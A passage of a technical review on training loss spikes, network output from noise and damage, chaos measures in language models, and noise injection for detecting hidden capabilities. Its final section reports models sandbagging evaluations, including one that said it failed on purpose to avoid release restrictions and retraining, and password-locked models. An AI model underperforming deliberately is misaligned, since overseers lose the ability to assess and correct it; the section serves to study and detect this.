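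Chen and colleagues call these slow failures time-bomb spikes, because the run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. They studied fast spikes separately, mainly in models whose normalisation layers had no adjustable weights. During a fast spike, a few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. In one case, the text ended in "Command" and the correct next token was "ery", to make "Commandery". The loss on "ery" was 610, whereas a token given a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 14. Replacing "Command" with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7.

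Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well overall. Skipping batches that set off a spike, and restoring the optimiser's earlier state, only postponed the next spike. The failure becomes visible at the extreme tokens, but its cause lies in the weights or in the optimiser's state. Giving the normalisation layers adjustable weights removed the fast spikes in all five pairs of runs that the group compared.

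### Spikes from ordinary randomness

A spike may not need an unusual cause. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) produced spikes in a model with a fixed, bowl-shaped loss. The catapult explanation cannot apply there because this loss has no flatter region for the model to move to.

The model learns to predict a number from a fixed random mixture of 20,000 inputs, where the i-th input has a typical size of i^(−α). The largest input accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total variance when α = 0.3 and about 53 per cent when α = 0.9. The researchers raised the learning rate until training diverged. With α = 0.3, the loss went from stable to divergent without any spikes, while with α = 0.9 it spiked at learning rates just below the point of divergence.

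Small random batches make every step slightly wrong, and the errors build up as the weights move around the minimum. If thousands of directions contribute similar amounts to the loss, their random fluctuations cancel and the total stays steady, but if a few directions dominate, the loss surges whenever the accumulated error points along one of them. Researchers call this uneven distribution of contributions heavy-tailed, and word frequencies in natural language are also heavy-tailed.

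Batch noise also lowers the largest stable learning rate. For small batches of B examples, training in this model diverges above the value of η that satisfies

(1/B) Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2 − ηλᵢ) = 1,

where λᵢ are the curvatures in the different directions. Suppose there are 99 directions, each with a curvature of 1, and every batch holds one example. The limit is then 0.02, whereas the rule without noise would give 2. The noise in each step grows with the total loss, so an error in one direction adds noise in all the others.

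Tian and Paquette then provoked spikes in a language model with 1.3 billion weights by changing one setting of the optimiser AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, and the setting β₂ controls how slowly that estimate changes. Suppose there is no momentum and a gradient that has long been 0.01 suddenly jumps to 1. If β₂ is 0.95, AdamW divides the new gradient by 0.22, so the step is about 4.5 times the learning rate. If β₂ is 0.999, it divides by only 0.033, so the step is about 30 times the learning rate.

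Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 produced loss spikes. Two runs trained on the same data in the same order, but with different random initial weights, spiked at different steps, although their ordinary fluctuations in loss coincided. If a single bad batch had caused the spikes, both runs would have spiked at the same step. The researchers also simulated six of the model's layers from a saved checkpoint. The simulated loss had bumps for the settings that caused spikes in the real model and was smoother for the normal setting.

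The simulation is better at identifying risky settings than at predicting individual spikes. It produced bumps for a run that had no spike in the first 1,000 steps after the checkpoint, and the bumps moved when the simulation's random seed changed. It also left out interactions between layers, and Tian and Paquette say that it cannot account for the full size of the real spikes.

### A claimed common pattern

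Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose classification of training disturbances appeared at the start of this report, argue that if different disturbances end in the same kind of failure, the cause of a particular spike may matter less than the state it leads to. They disturbed training runs 20 to 40 per cent of the way through, using GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million weights and several reinforcement-learning methods, in which a program learns from rewards. In one simulated running task, a single jump in the learning rate permanently ruined a method called PPO, while two other methods that had been performing about equally well recovered from the same jump.

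After each disturbance, the researchers measured whether gradients from different batches still pointed in similar directions. This agreement dropped sharply and in nearly the same way after every kind of disturbance, but what happened next differed greatly. The researchers interpret the drop as crossing a shared boundary into instability.

| Disturbance | Steps to recover | Intensity of the instability |
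|---|---|---|
| Jump in the learning rate | No measurable delay | 5.0 |
| Noise in the weights | No measurable delay | 7.0 |
| Reversed gradients | 113 | 219.3 |

The table undermines the idea of a shared boundary. If agreement between gradients drops even when training recovers at once, the drop is a sign that something disturbed the run, but not a good guide to whether the run will fail. The disturbances also weren't measured on a common scale, so reversed gradients may have done more harm simply because they were a larger disturbance. The group found that a combined summary of many training measurements changed before performance collapsed, but only by looking back at runs whose outcome it already knew. It presents the framework as an interpretation and doesn't claim that the framework can predict failures.

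### Spikes recorded in full-scale runs

Two reports from the same developers contain detailed records of spikes that nobody provoked. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the training of a model with 70 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens. Its authors compare the loss y at each step with m, the median of recent losses, using

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their own running median. They count a spike when z exceeds 5, which means that the loss is more than five typical fluctuations above its recent level. *K2-Horizon* uses the same measure. In its largest model, one single-step spike took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 typical fluctuations, and training continued unaffected. During another, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and the run had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

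The vast majority of loss spikes in K2-V2 occurred in the first 40 per cent of training. The learning rate in that run decreased gradually, while most K2-Horizon runs kept it at its peak throughout.

| K2-Horizon model | Learning rate | Spikes in the first 40 per cent of the run | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | Falling | 91% | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | Constant | 46% | 0.1 |
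| 7 billion | Constant | 43% | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | Constant | 52% | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | Constant | 67% | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | Constant | 49% | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, second phase | Constant | 62% | 4.6 |

The K2-Horizon team suspects that the constant learning rate caused the late spikes. The small-scale experiments support this, because a high learning rate sets off or worsens most of the failures they produced. But the only K2-Horizon model with a falling rate is also the smallest, so comparing the models does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Size alone is a poor predictor of stability here, since the 7-billion-weight model needed more rollbacks than the 32-billion-weight one, even though both trained on the same batches in the same order.

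The records also give evidence on whether particular data cause spikes. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor repeatedly resumed the run from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. After returning to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. If it used the same batches again, those batches were harmful only in combination with a particular state of the weights and optimiser. Chen and colleagues cite a matching result from PaLM, whose developers replayed the batches around a spike from a different checkpoint and saw no spike.

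### Rival explanations

Each explanation of loss spikes predicts something different about what should prevent them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are too large for the curvature | A lower learning rate prevents spikes, and runs end in flatter places | Exact in the two-weight model, but untested in large runs |
| The optimiser's estimate of gradient size is out of date | A lower β₂ prevents spikes | Changing β₂ alone switched spikes on in a model with 1.3 billion weights |
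| Random errors accumulate in a few steep directions | The timing changes with the starting weights, even with the same data | Observed in the same model, though the simulation does not reproduce whole spikes |
| The data are bad | The same batches cause a spike from any checkpoint | Heavy artificial noise causes divergence, but replays of real spikes point to the state of the model as well |
| Output logits drift and rounding errors grow | Higher precision prevents late failures | Confirmed in models with 28 million weights |

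Several of these explanations can apply to the same run. For example, an out-of-date estimate makes some steps too large, and a large step does the most harm in a steep direction. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion weights, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. The model's developers skipped the update when a spike began and randomly put the same data back into later batches. They found that this improved the loss and the model's test scores. Chen's group found that skipping only delayed spikes, but it used a different procedure and much higher learning rates.

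Outside language modelling, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports loss spikes from which training on molecules did not recover. The researchers could not trace them to particular data, and changing how they split the molecules into tokens did not stop them. Lowering β₂ and moving normalisation earlier in each layer prevented the spikes, but the researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible.

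### Whether small failures match large ones

The strongest reason to trust small-scale experiments is that they reproduce measurable internal changes seen in large models, the growth of attention scores and output logits, as well as a bad loss curve. Remedies developed for large models also work in small ones, but this is weaker evidence because one such remedy, QK-layernorm, stops failures that have quite different triggers.

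The main reason for doubt is that researchers have to use extreme conditions to make a small model fail. Chen's group used a peak learning rate of 0.1 in its precision experiment, about 700 times the rate in the largest K2-Horizon model. Small models tolerate higher rates, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the group warns that its findings may not carry over to natural spikes in larger models. The experiments with noisy text are also artificial. Real web pages contain strings of random characters, but few text collections contain 30 per cent or more random tokens drawn from a set of five.

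A more direct test would start from a real failure. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an earlier model with 65 billion weights, describes two severe spikes whose records the developers saved for other researchers. An experimenter could replay a spike from a checkpoint just before it, using the same batches and changing only the numerical precision, β₂ or the learning rate each time. If higher precision alone prevented the spike, rounding errors would be part of its cause in a large model too.

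## Chaotic behaviour and output generated from noise

A network can keep producing output that no longer depends properly on its input. It may produce patterns from its training while its input is constant or random, or write text that follows its own earlier words instead of the prompt. Researchers have treated such output as evidence of what the network has learned, as a source of new ideas and as a sign of chaos. The output may also come from the disturbance itself, or from the small number of responses the network can produce.

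### Stored patterns from a damaged network

In *Death of a Gedanken Creature*, the physicist Stephen Thaler (1995) described an imaginary animal with a very small brain. Its network computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two sensory cells. When exactly one cell is active, the animal is facing a predator, and the output is 1, for "flee". When both or neither are active, it is facing food, and the output is 0, for "approach".

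Thaler then cut the connection whose weight was −2 while both cells were active. The output changed from 0 to 1, so the animal fled from its food. Thaler calls this a hallucination of a predator. But the network has only two possible outputs, so any damage that changes the output must produce the other one.

A larger version had six neurons and 15 trained weights. Thaler held both inputs at ½, meaning neither food nor predator, and cut connections at random in 10,000 simulated deaths. The network again produced outputs of 0 and 1, and with more advanced damage it also produced outputs around 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Thaler suggested that 0.27 could stand for dangerous food, 0.73 for a slow predator, and 0.50 for either nothing or an equal mixture of the two. He added that these were human interpretations, and that the animal would need another network to give the values meaning.

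There is a plainer explanation for at least one of them. Networks trained in this way usually had an output neuron that computed

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where s is the neuron's total input. If Thaler's network used this function, an output of 0.50 means that s was zero, either because the remaining inputs cancelled or because the damage had removed them. An untrained network can give 0.50 for the same reason. Thaler did not report a comparison with one.

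### When damage imitates an input

Thaler called his explanation the virtual input effect. Later layers receive only the activations of earlier ones, so they respond the same way whether a change in those activations comes from sensory input or from a severed connection.

The lamp example shows when this holds exactly. With both switches up, the hidden activations (h₁, h₂) are (2, 1). Cutting both links from the second switch changes them to (1, 0), the same pair as when only one switch is up, so the lamp comes on. Cutting only the second switch's link to h₁ changes them to (1, 1), which no switch position produces in the intact network, and the output is −1, which the intact network never gives. Damage can therefore put a network into a familiar state, which leads to a stored response, or into an unfamiliar state, which can lead to a new one.

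*Virtual Input Phenomena*, an account by Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, describes a similar experiment from 1995. A network had learned to turn three whole numbers into patterns with fourfold symmetry. Its inputs were then held at (0, 0, 0) while its connections were gradually cut. It mostly produced patterns from its training until about 20 per cent of the connections were gone, when it produced a less symmetric pattern that it had never learned. The company calls this a confabulation. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so cutting the connections from the inputs could not have affected the output. The changes must have come from cuts to the biases and to later connections.

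### A second network as judge

By 1998 Thaler was using noise as well as permanent damage. In *The Emerging Intelligence and Its Critical Look at Us* (Thaler, 1998), he wrote that as the noise increases, a network's output moves from the known to slight variations on it, and then to the absurd. He expected to find useful ideas in the middle of that range. To pick them out, he designed what he called the Creativity Machine, which works in four steps.

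1. A generator network learns from examples in some field.
2. Noise or damage disturbs its connections while it runs.
3. A second network, the critic, scores each output for usefulness or value.
4. In many versions, the critic also adjusts the size of the disturbance to get more outputs that are both plausible and useful.

According to Imagination Engines, the first versions progressively damaged the generator, while later ones used temporary fluctuations in the weights. From 2005 the generator could also learn from its own best outputs.

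After training on about a dozen Christmas carols, one machine produced the line "All men go to good earth", which Thaler found rational and profound. He did not say how many other lines it produced, so it is unclear whether good ones were common or somebody chose the best of thousands.

Thaler was replying to an editorial by Susan Gunn. By his account, she objected that a machine would face far too many combinations to search, and compared the brain to a radio receiver for thoughts from another world. His answer to the first objection is reasonable, because a search that starts from learned rules and gradually loosens them can avoid most of the absurd combinations. Whether it finds good ones depends on the critic, and he did not compare the method with other ways of searching.

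| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Damage can produce stored responses under a constant input | Shown in small networks, and easy to check by hand |
| Moderate disturbance can produce new patterns | Shown in small networks, although new does not mean useful |
| Creativity Machines outperform people at designing materials and composing music | Stated in the 1998 article without data |
| Near-death experiences come from memories that a dying brain activates | An analogy with the simulations, without data from patients |
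| A network that turns its own noise into a sense of self is conscious | The 1998 article suggests asking it, but a network can learn to say "yes" whether or not it is conscious |

Anyone can repeat the first animal's breakdown with pencil and paper. Repeating the 10,000 deaths exactly is harder because the article does not list the trained weights. Other researchers studying how networks forget old tasks have recovered stored patterns from intact networks by feeding them random activity. This independently supports the general effect, but not Thaler's conclusions about creativity or consciousness.

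### Transformers that receive noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random noise to an unmodified CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and recorded the activations in each layer.

To look for concepts in these activations, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a few entries in a large dictionary,

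x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is a direction in the activations, fᵢ is how strongly that direction is present and b is a constant. For CLIP, each dictionary had 49,152 directions to describe 768 activations. The autoencoders in this experiment learned only from noise.

The researchers then showed CLIP 50,000 ordinary photographs and found the 16 that activated each direction most. For many directions, these photographs had closely related labels. Some directions also passed a stricter test, in which adding the direction to CLIP's activations for 32 neutral pictures made the model give all 32 the concept's label.

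The photographs show that noise activates some of the same directions as real objects do, not that CLIP "saw" these objects in the noise. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives a reason for caution. If a random network can also yield directions that look meaningful, their coherence alone is weak evidence of learning, and the main experiments on CLIP had no untrained network for comparison. The steering test is stronger evidence, because an untrained network has not learned which labels belong to which pictures.

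The concepts found also depend on the particular dictionary. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on noise with different settings and random seeds, the two sets shared 35 per cent of their concepts in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in deeper layers.

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues shuffled normal inputs, this time using autoencoders trained on normal images and text. Shuffling small patches of pictures activated up to 38 more concepts per picture, on average, than the originals did. Shuffling single words in text given to Pythia-160M activated up to 81 more. Shuffling larger pieces had less effect. The researchers interpret the increase as a wider search for structure by the model. It may also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations could need more features to describe unusual ones, whether or not each feature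 still represents a concept.

### The link to hallucinated text

The same study connected concepts to hallucination, defined in this experiment as summary content that the source did not support. A 2-billion-weight Gemma model summarised 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully hallucinated). A linear formula based on the concepts active while Gemma read an article correctly predicted whether the score would be above or below the median in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It explained about 27 per cent of the variation in scores.

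The researchers then suppressed the ten concepts most tied to hallucination. In the quarter of summaries with the highest scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is evidence for those particular concepts only if suppressing ten random ones in the same way lowers the average less.

These articles were ordinary text, not noise. Concepts active during reading helped predict hallucination, but applying the findings from noise to hallucinated summaries is still an inference.

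Thaler's effect and this one overlap but are not the same. Thaler damaged the weights and observed the output, whereas Suresh and colleagues changed the input and mostly observed internal activations. A cut in the first layer can have exactly the same effect as a different input, as in the lamp example, but only if a single input would produce the changes in all the hidden neurons at once. In both experiments, the trained weights restrict what the network can do with a meaningless signal. A direct test would apply both disturbances to one network and then to an untrained copy.

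### Measuring how fast differences grow

A network that gives strange output is not necessarily chaotic. In the study of dynamical systems, chaos means behaviour that follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into a cycle, while tiny differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures that growth. If two states start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after n steps is approximately

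dₙ ≈ d₀e^(λn).

Suppose λ is 0.1 per step and the states differ by one millionth. The difference reaches size one when

n = ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138 steps.

Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only about 69 steps. With λ = −0.1, the difference would instead shrink to about a millionth of a millionth after 138 steps.

A system can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. For example, doubling a number at every step gives λ = ln 2, about 0.69, but the number grows forever. The formula stops holding once the difference becomes as large as the system allows. Some growing differences never follow it, such as the gap between the separate training runs of ResNet-20 described earlier.

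For a language model, a step can be one layer or one generated token. A difference grows only 3.3-fold over 12 layers at λ = 0.1 before reaching the output, but during generation it can keep growing for thousands of tokens.

### Growth through the layers

Farid measured exponents across the layers of two small Pythia models at several points in training. For each layer, he took the most that a tiny change to the activations could grow in any direction, then subtracted the growth of the activations as a whole. He also measured the largest growth through all the layers together.

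| Measure | Pythia-70M, start | Pythia-70M, end | Pythia-160M, start | Pythia-160M, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers (1 = complete) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the whole network only slightly more so. This is possible because the layers stretch changes in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two activations by 4 and the second by ¼, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can enlarge a change fourfold, but together they leave every change unchanged in size. If both layers stretched the same activation, a change in it would grow sixteenfold.

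In the trained Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the worst possible small change grows about a thousandfold. Part of this growth reflects larger activations overall. If the layers were completely aligned, the table's figures would imply growth by a factor of tens of trillions. The measurements used eight prompts of 16 tokens, and they describe the worst direction, which a random change would mostly miss.

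*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tracked ordinary small changes through the layers of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Doubling the initial change also doubled its size in the middle layers, unless the initial change was so small that rounding errors dominated. The researchers suggest that the changes shrink in the last layers as the choice of next token becomes fixed. Growth in the early layers is therefore a poor guide to whether the output will change.

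### Reasoning traces that suddenly part

Jaca and colleagues also had the same model write out its reasoning from prompts they had altered by adding a tiny amount of noise to the numbers that represent them. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its token choices involved no randomness.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first. While they matched, the difference between their activations could shrink, giving a negative exponent. Then the texts diverged at one token, and the difference in activations suddenly grew.

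Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5.00 and the second most likely has 4.99. If the noise lowers the higher logit by 0.004, both runs choose the same token and continue with the same text. If the noise lowers it by 0.02, the second token is chosen instead, and every later step starts from a different text. The runs diverge suddenly because each step selects a whole token, not because a difference grows smoothly from step to step.

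For this reason, Jaca and colleagues say that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They recommend counting the tokens before the texts first differ. Farid likewise lists the exponent for ordinary text generation as unmeasured.

The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. With very short windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the generated tokens were still identical. With long windows, they diverged, but later than with very short ones. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward, although the results for generated text come from a single model.

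### Repetition as a cycle

Ordinary generation can also become cyclic. Farid had GPT-2 continue 40 prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and 37 of the texts ended in a repeating loop. Each repetition made the next more likely. In the median loop, the smallest gap between a repeated token and the next most probable token grew from 0.36 logits in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

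Random sampling can break such a loop. The program divides the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so a higher T gives tokens other than the most likely one a greater chance. If the top token's logit is Δ above that of its only close competitor, the chance of leaving the loop at that step is roughly e^(−Δ/T) when T is small. For Δ = 2.33 and T = 0.5, this is about 1 per cent. In free sampling, 68 per cent of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop at T = 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above.

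Looping text depends mostly on the model's own recent output and little on the original prompt. Other tokens still have some probability, so a loop does not show that the repeated text was the only possible continuation.

### A loop without discrete tokens

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the sudden jumps by never choosing a token. A language model represents each token at its input by a list of numbers called an embedding. Jones fed back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the model's own next-token probabilities:

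next input = Σ pₜeₜ.

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "no". The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the context never grows. Two states can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, which makes it possible to measure a Lyapunov exponent.

Jones varied the temperature and added a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations in one layer. The main vector was the average difference between a model's activations for eight philosophical sentences and eight everyday ones. The loop behaved in one of three ways, depending on the settings.

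- It settled on a steady state that fed back the same average every time.
- It entered a cycle. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most probable tokens of one cycle read "is it is it", and those of another read "The existence", paragraph after paragraph.
- It behaved chaotically, for instance by switching irregularly between "The question" and "The existence".

The effect of temperature is easiest to see with two tokens. If the leading token has probability p, then p changes with the token's logit lead at a rate of p(1 − p)/T. For a lead of 4 logits, this rate is 0.0007 at T = 0.5, 0.052 at T = 2 and 0.024 at T = 10. At low temperature, the leading token has nearly all the probability, so small changes in the logits have almost no effect. At high temperature, dividing by T weakens these changes. The averages are most sensitive at temperatures in between, where several tokens have substantial probability.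 Chaos may still not occur at these temperatures, because the rest of the network also stretches or shrinks the difference.

The loop met the test for chaos at 30 per cent of the settings in one detailed map of Qwen2.5-0.5B and at 21 per cent in a map of Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect is not limited to small models.

The meaning of the steering vector had little effect on the amount of chaos. On one map, steering towards philosophy made 6.8 per cent of settings chaotic, while three random vectors of the same size, used as controls, gave 7.6, 8.3 and 12.5 per cent. This rules out any special link between philosophy and chaos. The vector's direction did affect which text the cycles repeated. Chaos appeared even when a single random vector replaced the whole prompt.

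### Whether "chaos" is the right word

The word "chaotic" fits the continuous loop best. Jones ran each loop twice, changing only how the computer grouped the loops for processing, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding. At 64-bit precision, the two runs moved more than 1 per cent apart for 190 of 192 chaotic loops, but stayed within 1 per cent for 182 of 192 periodic ones. When the grouping was the same, all the repeated runs were identical to the last bit.

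Rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ should grow to a difference of 1 per cent after about 107 steps if the exponent is 0.3, a typical value in one of the maps. The observed separation times were close to those calculated from each loop's exponent.

When the same experiment was run at 16-bit precision, which is common in practice, almost all the loops instead separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. Two runs drifting apart on ordinary hardware is therefore weak evidence of chaos, because coarse rounding can separate them even when the system isn't chaotic.

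Short runs can also make a loop look chaotic when it would eventually settle into a cycle. Jones continued 192 of the apparently chaotic loops from each of two maps for 100,000 steps. On one map 16 settled into cycles, and on the other 49 did, in some cases only after more than 90,000 steps. Numerical errors also produced falsely positive exponents in early runs of the largest models. Repeating the measurement with a smaller initial difference helps detect these errors, because only an exponent caused by rounding would change.

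The strict definition of chaos also doesn't suit ordinary text generation. A program that always picks the most probable token and reads a limited number of past tokens has a finite number of possible contexts. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are eight contexts, so one recurs after at most eight steps and the text repeats from there. A real model has so many contexts that it may never reach a repeat, but because the number is still finite, it cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. The definition doesn't suit random sampling either, because two texts can then diverge by chance alone.

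Jaca and colleagues use broader evidence to argue for chaos. In the last layer, the activations returned close to earlier states in patterns like those of known chaotic systems, and their path occupied far fewer dimensions than the model has. But structured text can also produce some of these patterns, and the researchers traced the grid-like ones to lists and repeated phrases. Their evidence is stronger for sensitivity to small changes than for chaos.

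"Sensitivity" is also the better term than "chaos" for behaviour across the layers of a single pass. Chaos is a property of long-run behaviour, and a pass ends after a fixed number of layers, each with different weights.

### What erratic output says about stored knowledge

Erratic output can contain evidence of learning. Cutting connections at random does not by itself create fourfold symmetry, so the patterns in Thaler's experiment must have come partly from the trained weights. The order in which the patterns appeared depended on which connections he happened to cut, and is weak evidence of how the network had stored them. Similarly, damaged models needed knowledge of language to write aphasia-like speech, even when the resemblance to patients' speech was accidental.

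A wrong or unstable answer is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Jones gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 96 additions of two-digit numbers and let it reason with averaged embeddings before answering. At a temperature of 1, it got 23 right, and changing how the problems were grouped changed 56 per cent of its answers. At a temperature of about 2.5, it got 90 right, and changing the grouping changed none of its answers. The weights were the same at both temperatures, so the model could already add when it was failing.

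A chaotic loop did not predict poor answers in normal use once the difficulty of the problems was taken into account. Jones asked the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to multiply 4,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, using ordinary sampling. Its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that made the continuous loop chaotic. After adjustment for difficulty, its accuracy was 0.15 points higher on those prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

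## Using noise to test for hidden abilities and fragile safety training

A model can fail at a task it is able to do, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did with two-digit addition, and some of these failures may be deliberate. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging. A developer could make a model sandbag to avoid restrictions on its release, or a model could sandbag because of a goal it acquired in training. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed using weight noise to detect sandbagging.

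1. Noise should almost never make a large improvement to a model that is already doing its best.
2. In a sandbagging model, noise will sometimes break the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact.
3. A large improvement under noise is therefore a sign of sandbagging.

### The improvement ratio

Tice and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a model's weights and give it the same questions again. They raise the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because the models became incoherent beyond that, and run the whole sweep five times. This produces about 500 noisy versions of the model. They then calculate

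improvement ratio = best score of any noisy version / score without noise.

A model that scores 40 per cent without noise and 60 per cent in its best noisy version has a ratio of noisy to noiseless score of 1.5. An evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't need to know their values or to have worked examples for further training.

The researchers tested three kinds of sandbagging. In the simplest, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They also used password-locked models, which developers had fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password.

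In the last kind, the researchers prompted Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, to do its best on school mathematics problems. They then gave it a developer's note saying that a score above 5 per cent in arithmetic would stop its release and lead to training that removed its knowledge of arithmetic. For comparison, they also tested every model under standard conditions, which meant an ordinary prompt, the password or a note that penalised low scores instead.

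| Sandbagging | Model | Test | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio under standard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Instructed | Mistral-7B | School science | 2.44 | 1.07 |
| Instructed | Phi-3-medium | School science | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Password-locked | DeepSeek-7B | School mathematics | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Password-locked | Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
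| Incentive | Mistral Large | School mathematics | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every combination of model and test, although the two groups nearly overlapped. The lowest average for a sandbagging model was 1.18, and the highest under standard conditions was 1.14. A simple classifier using only the ratio was correct 96.2 per cent of the time on models left out of its training data.

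Without noise, Mistral Large solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems, while two noisy versions solved all 30. In its wrong answers, the original model said it was failing on purpose to stay below the threshold, but the two noisy versions never mentioned the note. This is good evidence that noise disrupted the model's response to the incentive. However, it comes from one model in one scenario, and the runs were too expensive to repeat often enough to calculate error bars. The underperformance was also easy to disrupt, since deleting a remark about monitoring from the prompt removed it without any noise.

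When a prompt tells a model to fail, noise may simply make the model worse at following instructions. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to get at most a certain percentage of its answers right, and varied only that percentage to rule out prompt length as another explanation. Noise raised the model's score by more than 10 per cent at every limit below 70 per cent. This result still concerns obedience to an instruction, which may be more fragile than a tendency trained into the weights.

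### Standard models that improve under noise

The loss curves upward around a minimum, so random changes to the weights there raise it on average, which gives some support to the assumption that noise rarely helps. But pretraining minimises the average loss over an enormous mixture of text, and a model can do that without doing as well as possible on each task.

Suppose a model has one weight w, and its losses on two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their sum is lowest at w = 0, where each loss is 1. Moving the weight to 0.2 raises the sum from 2 to 2.08, but it lowers the first loss to 0.64 and raises the second to 1.44. Any small change therefore improves performance on one task, even though the model started at the minimum of the summed loss and had no hidden abilities.

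Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that large language models behave in much the same way. They measured the share of random changes that help with a task,

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m],

where s is the score on the task, ε is Gaussian noise in the weights and m is the required gain. With m = 0, this counts every noisy copy that does at least as well as the original. On a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the share rose from 0 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 64 per cent for one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, halfway along the sweep that Tice and colleagues use.

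The noisy copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including programming and chemistry, and found that copies good at one task were often bad at others. The rankings differed more from task to task in larger models. They describe a model surrounded by many such specialists as lying in a thicket.

To make use of the specialists, they developed a method called RandOpt.

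1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, adding different Gaussian noise to each.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 examples of a task.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and take the most common answer.

The method computes no gradients, but it needs a lot of computation. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) measures the computation needed for the search as the number of copies times the number of examples, which here comes to a million generated answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions that were not used for selection.

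| Model | Countdown, original | Countdown, RandOpt | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo3-7B, base version | 9.8 | 30.2 | 78.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

Llama's score on Countdown rose 5.9-fold, more than the fivefold rise that Tice and colleagues found in the password-locked DeepSeek model. The comparison isn't exact, because RandOpt draws ten times as many noisy copies and combines the answers of the best 50 by vote. A single selected copy scored substantially lower than the 50 combined, but still much higher than the original model.

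Gan and Isola considered whether their models had been sandbagging. Their best evidence against this comes from the base version of OLMo3-7B, which improved on every task. Its developers have published its training data and methods, which include no training to underperform.

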